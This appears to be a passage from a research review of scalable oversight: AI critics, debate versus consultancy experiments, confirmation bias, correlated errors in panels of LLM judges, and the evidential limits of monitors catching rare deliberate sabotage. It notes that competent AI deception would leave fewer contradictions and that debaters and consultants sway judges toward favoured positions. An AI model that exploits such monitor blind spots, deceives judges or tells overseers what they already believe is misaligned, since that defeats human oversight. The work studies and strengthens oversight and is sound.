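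McAleese and colleagues extended the approach to code in 2024 with CriticGPT. Jain and colleagues call the result mixed because CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more real bugs also tends to report more imaginary ones.

In a Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues gave different groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The most informative results are for the 280 low-confidence sentences, on which the fact-checker was less accurate than unaided people.

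Individual raters working alone were right 67.3% of the time in this round. Those who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. If half the sentences were accurate and raters made both kinds of error equally often, that is a rise from 0.09 to 0.16 bits per rating. The evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

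Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, at 86%. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Overall, the extra material didn't help significantly.

One group of raters saw a simple debate consisting of two full AI reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, statistically indistinguishable from that of raters working alone. They did not adopt the AI's errors, but they did not benefit when it was right either. The researchers suspect that some raters ignored the reports, which together were twice as long as the next longest form of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

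This fits the first of Elasky's conditions, since the AI was less accurate than the rater and its critiques helped little. Its search results were still useful, so an assistant can evidently supply good evidence even when it draws worse conclusions from that evidence than the judge does.

The best overall results came from letting the AI decide the sentences on which it was more than 62% confident and having a majority vote of raters decide the rest. This method was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% when raters had the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may slightly inflate it. Some raters in the 91.3% trial had also practiced in earlier rounds.

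With practice, raters without help improved from 75.1% correct on the full set of sentences to 82.7% in a later round. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

It is unclear whether reading the evidence slowed raters down. Raters in the 91.3% trial judged 14.8 sentences an hour, compared with 25.2 for the unaided raters in the first round, but the unaided raters worked on the full set, most of which was easier.

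### A second attempt, on harder and more varied tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat this success on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. They used GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, none recruited for expertise. On the main test set, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the raters was right 49.9% of the time. Sending some questions to people raised the AI's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

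People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Google DeepMind's fact-checker had been fairly well calibrated, which was essential to dividing the work successfully.

Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where it was unsure. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. Raters gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so about two thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. Raters also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even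 when the second was correct.

Splitting questions into smaller parts for people to answer helped on some tasks but not on deception. The AI might divide a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and never ask people whether the other party was behaving suspiciously. Yet people seem to have the most to add on deception. In one set of conversations, they noticed attempts at manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. Some researchers have left Google DeepMind to continue this work at Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. It plans to spend its first six months building better judges.

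### False alarms when faults are rare

A critique can help a reviewer find more faults but also lead them to reject more good work. Whether the critique is useful overall depends on how common faults are. In an invented example, a reviewer working alone rejects 40% of faulty functions and 5% of correct ones. With critiques, the reviewer rejects 70% of faulty functions but also 20% of correct ones. The table gives the calculated information per function for this reviewer and for the judge from the larger Qwen pairing, whose rates come from the results of Elasky and colleagues.

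| | Faulty functions rejected | Correct functions rejected | Bits if 50% are faulty | Bits if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewer, alone | 40% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| Invented reviewer, with critiques | 70% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.016 |
| Qwen judge, solution only | 35% | 6% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Qwen judge, with one critique | 70% | 5% | 0.38 | 0.042 |

Critiques give the invented reviewer about a third more information when half the functions are faulty, but almost no extra information when 2% are. Critiques make a rejection weaker evidence of a fault, which matters more when faults are rare. Without critiques, the reviewer is eight times as likely to reject a faulty function as a correct one, so a rejection carries a weight of evidence of 3 bits. With critiques, the ratio falls to 3.5 and the weight to 1.8 bits. At a fault rate of 2%, the log odds that a function is faulty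 start at −5.6 bits, and a rejection raises the chance of a fault to only 14% without critiques and 7% with them.

However, critiques make acceptances more reliable. Among 1,000 functions, 20 of them faulty, the reviewer misses 12 faults without critiques and 6 with them. With critiques, the reviewer also rejects 147 more correct functions, or about 25 for each extra fault caught. Critiques are therefore worth having if missing a fault is more than 25 times as bad as rejecting a correct function, which could well be true of security holes.

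A team could have someone re-examine every rejected function instead of discarding it. Critiques would then add 153 functions to re-examine. If each took fifty minutes, the median time OpenAI's contractors spent on a review, this would take about 21 hours of work for each additional fault, even if the second reviewer never made a mistake.

The Qwen judge does not have this problem, because the critique doubled the share of faults the judge caught without making it reject more correct solutions. If 2% of solutions were faulty, the critique would still quadruple the information in its verdict and raise the share of the judge's rejections that are justified from 10% to 24%. These estimates assume that the judge's error rates would stay the same when faults are rare, whereas 26% to 40% of the solutions in the experiments were wrong.

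## How do a judge's prior beliefs affect what is learned?

If two judges disagree about how far to trust a speaker, the same transcript can inform one and mislead the other, even if both reason correctly. In an invented example, an AI consultant makes two unrelated claims to two judges. One judge is 90% sure that the first claim is true, and the other is 90% sure that it is false. Neither has any view on the second claim, which is true. Both initially think the consultant is equally likely to be a good source, right 90% of the time, or a bad one, right 20% of the time.

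After the opening claim, the judge who agrees with it becomes 76% sure that the consultant is a good source, and the judge who disagrees becomes 20% sure. When the consultant makes the next claim, the agreeing judge's credence in it rises from 50% to 73%, a gain of 0.55 bits. The disagreeing judge's credence falls from 50% to 34%, a loss of 0.57 bits. The average is −0.01 bits, almost the same as if neither judge had changed their credence.

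In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated a source as more reliable when it told them what they expected, and they became less confident in a claim when an unreliable source made it.

People can disagree more after seeing the same evidence, as a classic 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated. According to *Knowledge through social networks*, each participant read one article purporting to show that capital punishment deters crime and another purporting to show that it does not, and participants' beliefs moved further apart. Researchers still disagree about whether this is irrational. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differing definitions of polarization and cites cases in which some kinds of polarization are consistent with Bayes' theorem.

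More evidence may not bring judges with different prior beliefs into agreement. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which people with different background beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same data, and further data can entrench their disagreement. More deliberation may not help either. In the experiment reported in *Reasoning about climate change*, deliberation made people's evaluations of new arguments fit more closely with what they already believed. Judging arguments by what one already believes is often sensible, but it doesn't help an overseer whose background belief is wrong.

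### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played the debaters and the consultant. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each with three rounds in which the judge could ask questions.

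Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while assigned consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Under the symmetric formula, the information in a verdict rose from 0.05 to 0.12 bits with debate and fell from 0.04 to 0.03 bits with consultancy. The table splits the results by the judge's general view of COVID-19. Its last two columns give shares of all sessions, partly calculated from the reported totals.

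| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Mainstream judges started out only slightly more accurate than skeptics, because people who are right about a topic in general can still be wrong about a specific claim. For example, someone who correctly believes that masks work may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

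The paper emphasizes that mainstream judges benefited most from debate. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for skeptics. Relative to their starting accuracy, both groups gained about seven points from debate. The difference arose because consultancy hurt the mainstream judges and helped the skeptics. Mainstream judges corrected almost the same share of answers under both protocols, but they were misled nearly three times as often under consultancy. The contrast between the groups is uncertain, since a statistical test of whether the protocol's effect depended on the judge's beliefs was inconclusive (p = .13).

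A consultant's effect depended heavily on whether the judge already agreed. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 51% of sessions when the consultant argued for the wrong one, while judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right one. These judges were therefore only somewhat more receptive to the truth. When the consultant supported a right answer the judge already held, the judge kept it 90% of the time. Consultancy looks almost harmless when all these cases are averaged, with a drop of just 1.4 points.

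In debates, judges who started with a wrong answer were also less likely to correct it if they were more confident. Those who started with at most 40% confidence corrected it 62% of the time, compared with 33% for those who started above 70%. A judge who assigns the correct answer a probability of only 10% needs evidence with a weight of 3.2 bits to reach even odds.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence reports. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by reporting 50% every time.

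The researchers also gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not, so the debaters' knowledge did not reduce accuracy when both sides had it. An open consultant, which chooses its own side, could use that knowledge to pick the side the judge already favors. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models tended to prefer the position that suited the judge's persona over the one they had favored beforehand. A consultant that behaved this way would mostly tell judges what they already thought.

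Debaters can also influence judges without knowing their beliefs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation alone moved 369 judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average.

### When the judge has seen the AI's answer

In ordinary use, the overseer's strongest prior belief may be that the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges in this position by telling participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI was right on 75% of the questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers.

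In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Participants' log odds moved toward the model's initial answer by an average of 2.2 bits when it was right and 1.2 bits when it was wrong (both converted from natural logarithms). The conversations therefore helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but still made the model's wrong answers more convincing to them.

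Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. As a result, they moved 1.5 bits toward the model's answer, compared with 2.3 bits for the other participants, and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The model was wrong on only one question in four, so better performance on its mistakes had a limited effect on the average.

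The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model had initially chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had simply changed its answer. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer by asking in different ways, or did both. A system that deceives competently would contradict itself less often.

The second study gave judges far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave one probability before seeing GPT-4's answer and explanation, another after reading them, and a third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

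The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Ten people who researched without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time. The guidance may have failed partly because of its poor quality. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. In the second wave of the study, a bonus of $15 for almost every correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

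A judge who looks for a mistake and finds none should become more confident in the answer, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer, and a search would expose a mistake 80% of the time and never cast doubt on a correct answer. Finding nothing is then 2.3 bits of evidence that the answer is correct, and should raise the judge's confidence to 94%. If the search would expose a mistake only 20% of the time, finding nothing is 0.3 bits of evidence and should raise confidence to 79%. Even an ideal judge will therefore become more confident in some wrong answers. The danger is that non-experts who spend 20 minutes researching a question about law or surgery overestimate how likely they are to find a mistake.

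The study's main measure cannot show how much the judges learned, because overconfidence can raise it. Log odds on the correct answer rose by an average of 1.7 bits in the group without guidance and 1.4 bits in the group with it, after conversion from natural logarithms. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who starts at 50% and gives every AI answer 75% would average 0.8 bits of log odds on the correct answer and gain 0.19 bits of evidence. Giving every AI answer 99% would raise the average log odds to 3.3 bits, but the judge would lose 0.67 bits of evidence. The participants' individual probabilities would be enough to calculate the evidence they gained.

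*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, also reanalyzes the early trial in which people and a chatbot did better together than either did alone. On the exam questions, people were most accurate when they did not converse with the model. Their conversations averaged 4.5 turns when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered when they knew the subject and otherwise deferred to the model, though harder questions may instead have prompted longer conversations. Deferring in this way works as oversight only while people know things the model doesn't.

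### How judges can improve while the bits stay the same

Carro and colleagues measured judges' beliefs at two levels. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it had only funded exploratory research, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, the participant chose again. The study used 100 specific questions on ten topics and 507 people, each of whom saw one debate or consultancy.

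In the basic debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In assigned consultancy, with 80 people, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Under the symmetric formula, judges who are right 41.3% of the time before the debate supply 0.022 bits per verdict, and judges who are right 57.6% of the time after it supply 0.017, so by this measure the debate added no information. The formula counts verdicts that are wrong more than half the time as informative because reversing them would make them mostly right, but nobody would have known before the debate to reverse them.

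The problem is worse when the judges are grouped by whether their general view was correct. The numbers of people are calculated from the reported percentages, and the bits with the symmetric formula.

| Judge's general view | People | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
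| Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Among judges with a mistaken general view, the debate corrected 13 and misled only two. The formula still gives a loss of 0.27 bits, because these judges as a group went from reliably wrong to nearly random.

Most changes of mind were improvements, with 19 judges corrected and 4 misled. Judges who changed their opinion were therefore right 83% of the time, compared with about half the time for those who kept it. The conditional mutual information, calculated using these counts and assuming symmetric errors, is 0.06 bits. This is how much information the final verdict adds for someone who already knows the judge's first opinion.

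Measuring the evidence gained requires each judge's credences, but the confidence ratings are not probabilities. A rating of 0 meant "not at all confident", which could mean that the judge considered the two statements equally likely. The next table shows how much the result depends on how the ratings are interpreted, assuming that every judge reported the average confidence, which rose from 58 to 68 in debate and from 57 to 73 in consultancy.

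| How to read the rating | Evidence gained from debate (bits) | Evidence gained from consultancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of 60 means 60% | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| 0 means 50% and 100 means certainty | 0.20 | −0.33 |

Debate does better on either reading, but the estimated gain is more than four times as large on one as on the other. Asking judges for a probability from 0% to 100% for each statement would remove this ambiguity. Consultancy loses bits because judges became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

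If debate had merely confused judges into guessing, accuracy would have risen from 20% to about 50% among those with a mistaken general view and fallen among the others. Accuracy rose in both groups, although neither change was statistically significant by itself. The final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is also not clearly better than chance. The firmest result is that judges improved, and the size of the improvement depends on how many started with a mistaken view.

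Another group of 89 people answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. This may mean people had revised their general view as well as the specific belief, but the difference was not statistically significant.

After debate, judges were right more often when they were highly confident. When Carro and colleagues combined these judges with participants from a group experiment, overall accuracy was 61.3%. Accuracy was 75% for the 28% of judgments with a confidence rating of at least 85, which implies about 56% for the rest. A verdict carries 0.04 bits on its own and 0.06 bits if we also know whether the judge's confidence reached 85, again assuming symmetric errors.

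### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Without assigned beliefs, most of the leading models were initially right on at least 84% of the specific questions. Of the five models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after a debate. The researchers assigned priors by instructing models to adopt a correct or mistaken general view while remaining open to strong reasons to change it.

| Judge | Correct view assigned | Mistaken view assigned | Average |
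|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% | 52.3% to 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% | 52.5% to 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 94.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% | 53.8% to 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% | 50.3% to 60.1% |

The debate moved GPT-5.2 judges with a correct view 13 points toward the truth and those with a mistaken view 11 points away from it, so the average rose by only one point. The symmetric formula fails in the opposite way from the human case. For the judges with a mistaken view, it gives an increase from 0.35 to 0.69 bits because they became more reliably wrong.

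Consultancy had the reverse effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The judge's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its prior view was correct and rose from 11% to 21% when its prior view was mistaken. This would happen if the judge often deferred to the consultant, whichever view the consultant was assigned.

These results may reflect instruction following as much as belief change. When a model is told to hold a view and also to revise it if the arguments are strong enough, its verdict depends partly on which instruction it gives more weight. Models' confidence also followed the assigned view more closely than the truth, so the confidence filter that worked for people would select the wrong verdicts from a Claude judge with a mistaken view.

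Debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the three small open models. When Gemma 3 4B had no assigned view, debate lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments explains much of the poor performance. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

### Judges in groups

The largest gains for human judges came from combining their votes. After the experiment, the researchers sorted judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and compared their votes from before and after the debate. The accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028). Both methods gained 19.4 points, so weighted voting ended higher only because it started higher.

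Groups in which most members had a mistaken general view reached only 44.4% accuracy, even with weighted votes. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A group discussion then made participants more confident but no more accurate (62.2%).

When the judges were models, no voting or discussion method significantly improved overall accuracy from before the debate to the final decision, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy under weighted voting went from 52.5% to 55.3%. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%, mainly because correct majorities yielded to the minority or failed to reach agreement.

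In panels of seven Claude judges, members of a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for members of a mistaken minority. In panels that mixed different models and personas, members of a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for members of a mistaken minority, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

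## How much evidence does a decision need, and can several judges supply it?

The human judges in the New York debates were right 84% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what their mistakes cost. An overseer should accept an answer when

P(correct) / P(faulty) > cost of accepting a faulty answer / cost of rejecting a correct one

If accepting a faulty function is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the overseer should accept a function only when the odds that it is correct are at least 99 to 1, or 99% confidence. The weight of evidence required, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of those odds minus that of the prior odds. The table gives calculated values for an overseer who starts at even odds and for one who reviews code that is correct 98% of the time.

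| Confidence needed | Weight needed from 50% (bits) | Weight needed from 98% (bits) | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 99.9999% | 19.9 | 14.3 | 0.00002 |

A verdict from a judge who is right 84% of the time provides 2.4 bits of evidence. If an answer was equally likely to be correct or faulty before the verdict, the judge's approval justifies accepting it only if accepting a faulty answer is at most about five times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

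A requirement of 20 bits of evidence does not conflict with the one-bit limit on mutual information, because an overseer who is 99% sure there is no fault has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left. Going from 99% to 99.9999% takes another 13.3 bits of evidence but removes no more than those 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Because mutual information is an average, lowering the chance of a fault from one in a hundred to one in a million adds little to it, but that reduction matters a great deal if the fault would be a disaster.

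### Adding up independent verdicts

If judges' errors are independent given the correct answer, the evidence from their verdicts adds up. At 84% accuracy, each verdict contributes 2.4 bits for or against an answer. Three judges who agree supply 7.2 bits, which takes an overseer from even odds to 99.3% confidence. But three judges agree only 60% of the time. When they split two to one, two opposing verdicts cancel, and the remaining one leaves the overseer at 84% confidence. Overall, the majority of three judges is right 93% of the time.

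A panel of fixed size that decides by majority needs 15 judges to reach 99.9% accuracy. The sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, needs fewer verdicts on average. The overseer asks for one verdict at a time and stops when the log odds pass a limit in either direction. Each verdict moves the log odds 2.4 bits toward the truth 84% of the time and 2.4 bits away from it otherwise, an average of 1.63 bits toward the truth. Reaching the 10 bits needed for 99.9% takes about six verdicts on average. The overseer can't stop at exactly 99.9%, because each verdict moves the log odds by a fixed amount. Stopping when one side leads by four votes gives 99.87% after an average of 5.9 verdicts, and stopping at a lead of five gives 99.97% after an average of 7.3.

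### When every judge makes the same mistake

These figures do not hold if the judges share errors. Suppose one question in ten is misleading, so that the wrong answer looks right to anyone who checks it. For example, a faulty function might pass every test a reviewer would think to run. Each judge independently reports how the answer looks, with 92.5% accuracy. Each is then right on 0.9 × 92.5% + 0.1 × 7.5% = 84% of questions, as before. But even unlimited verdicts would reveal only how the answer looks, which matches the truth 90% of the time.

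| Judges | Weight if all agree, independent errors (bits) | Weight if all agree, shared errors (bits) | Mutual information, independent errors (bits) | Mutual information, shared errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 4.78 | 3.09 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 7.18 | 3.16 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 3.17 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With shared errors, a third judge who agrees with the other two adds less than a tenth of a bit. An overseer who ran Wald's test without knowing about the misleading questions would stop even sooner, after 4.7 verdicts on average, because the judges agree more often. The overseer would report 99.87% confidence but be right only 90% of the time. In general, if a share s of questions misleads every judge, no number of judges can push the odds above (1 − s)/s. To reach 99.9%, at most one question in a thousand can be misleading.

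Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit from a less abrupt model, in which each judge's tendency to err combines a difficulty common to all judges with some private noise. With unlimited judges of accuracy a, the lowest possible error rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the judges' underlying tendencies to err. On medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form, the average correlation among 12 language models was 0.55. At that correlation, judges who are each 84% accurate could not together get their error rate below 9%.

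The same paper defines the value of an added judge as the conditional mutual information between the truth and the new verdict, given the earlier verdicts. In the invented example, the second judge adds 0.21 bits if the judges' errors are independent and 0.08 if they are shared. Five models chosen by this measure had an error rate of 16.3% on the medical questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 17% for the best single model. Even the well-chosen panel was therefore only slightly more accurate than one model.

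### What panels of AI judges add

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small open models judge answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. They took the five best judges and tried all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than its best member. If the three models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 96.8% of the time. That would have raised the information in a verdict from 0.52 to 0.80 bits under the symmetric formula. No group debate among the judges matched its strongest member working alone. The judges also had a reference answer to compare with, which an overseer of a more capable system will not have.

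A common way to express this loss is the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's does:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would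 have been right on about 99.98%. When all nine agreed, the log odds that their label was correct were therefore 3.3 bits instead of about 12.

Some of those mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found the same pattern on RewardBench, a set of paired responses where one is known to be better. The nine models were worth 2.0 independent votes there, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. Asking the models to reason step by step on the sentence task made their errors more alike. Weighting votes by each judge's record closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Ten human annotators made less similar errors and were worth an estimated four to six votes, which may help explain why voting helped Carro's human judges more than the models.

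The most capable judges share the largest proportion of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
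| Six leading commercial models and five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

On the full set of 1,133 pairs, the ten open judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The three commercial models come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Mixing strong and weak models restores some independence, because the two groups tend to get different questions wrong. The mixed panel was still less accurate than the three commercial models on RewardBench, but it was more accurate on a harder set of safety questions (71.3% versus 68.0%).

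The effective number of votes can serve as a warning, but it can't be converted into weight of evidence. In the invented example with misleading questions, the error correlation is 0.48, which allows at most 2.1 effective votes. Multiplying by 2.4 bits gives 4.9 bits, well above the true limit of 3.17 bits. The effective number can also rise while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to simulate a group of judges failing together, which made the majority less reliable, yet the effective number calculated from the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

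Panels sometimes outperform their best judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations amounted to only 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The procedure in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) adds a judge only if doing so reduces the panel's error on held-out labelled examples by more than a set amount. On two of eight test sets, it stopped at one judge. On LLMBar, which includes adversarial examples, it used about 3.5 judges per question and was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for all seven together. The procedure had an advantage, however, because it was given the type of each example.

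### Learning how much to trust each judge

Li argues for keeping weak judges. In theory, an extra verdict never reduces the information available to someone who knows how all the judges err. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, calibrating all 174 judges gave an average logarithmic loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate.

Those losses look too low. In natural logarithms, the loss on a wrong verdict is at least 0.69. On another test set, JudgeBench, Li's average loss of 0.016 implies that at most 2.3% of the panel's verdicts were wrong, although 26% had been wrong before calibration. A simple correction to the panel's combined score would not normally remove nearly all of its errors. It could if the right answer almost always carried the same label, because the correction could then predict the label without the judges. The theorem holds regardless, but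 the measured advantage is weak evidence for large panels.

Finding out how judges err also requires questions with known answers, and the number needed grows quickly if the judges' errors interact. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, and a full table needs enough labelled examples of each pattern to estimate how often the answer is correct. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, found that simpler methods of combining verdicts had lower error than such a table in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them statistically clear. An overseer of a more capable system has few reliable labels on the questions that matter most, so may be unable to use the information in a large panel's verdicts.

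### Very rare failures

For very rare failures, the judge's false-alarm rate limits how much evidence an alarm can provide. Suppose one output in a million contains deliberate sabotage, so the log odds start at −19.9 bits. A judge catches every case but also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs. An alarm then provides 6.6 bits of evidence, which raises the probability of sabotage to only about one in 10,000. Even with perfect detection, an alarm cannot provide more than log₂(1 / false-alarm rate) bits. The false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a million for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong.

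If three such judges raise false alarms independently and all flag the same output, the odds that it is harmful are about even. But if one harmless output in a thousand looks suspicious to every judge, a unanimous alarm carries at most 10 bits of evidence, and 99.9% of unanimous alarms are still false.

The rate at which a judge misses faults likewise limits how much evidence an acceptance provides. An overseer whose code is correct 98% of the time needs 14.3 bits to reduce the chance of accepting faulty code to one in a million, so the judge may miss no more than about one fault in 20,000. Experiments with human judges are far too small to demonstrate such a rate. If a judge makes no mistakes in 150 independent test cases, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 2%, which supports a weight of about 5.6 bits per verdict. Demonstrating an error rate below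 one in a million takes about three million cases without a mistake.

### Declining to decide

A judge can abstain from ruling on a question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this option to a 1970 paper in which Chow weighed the harm of a mistake against the harm of abstaining. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as passing the question on, the judge should abstain whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 5%.

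If a judge abstains when it is less confident, its remaining verdicts can be much stronger evidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was at least 90% confident in 1,178 of 1,500 RewardBench verdicts, and 2.8% of those were wrong. The reported counts imply that about 8% of all its verdicts were wrong, so abstaining on the other fifth of the questions would raise the evidence from a verdict from about 3.5 bits to 5.1. But stated confidence alone is a poor basis for deciding when to abstain. On JudgeBench, the older GPT-4.1 was wrong in 22% of the verdicts in which it was at least 90% confident, and these carried only 1.8 bits each.

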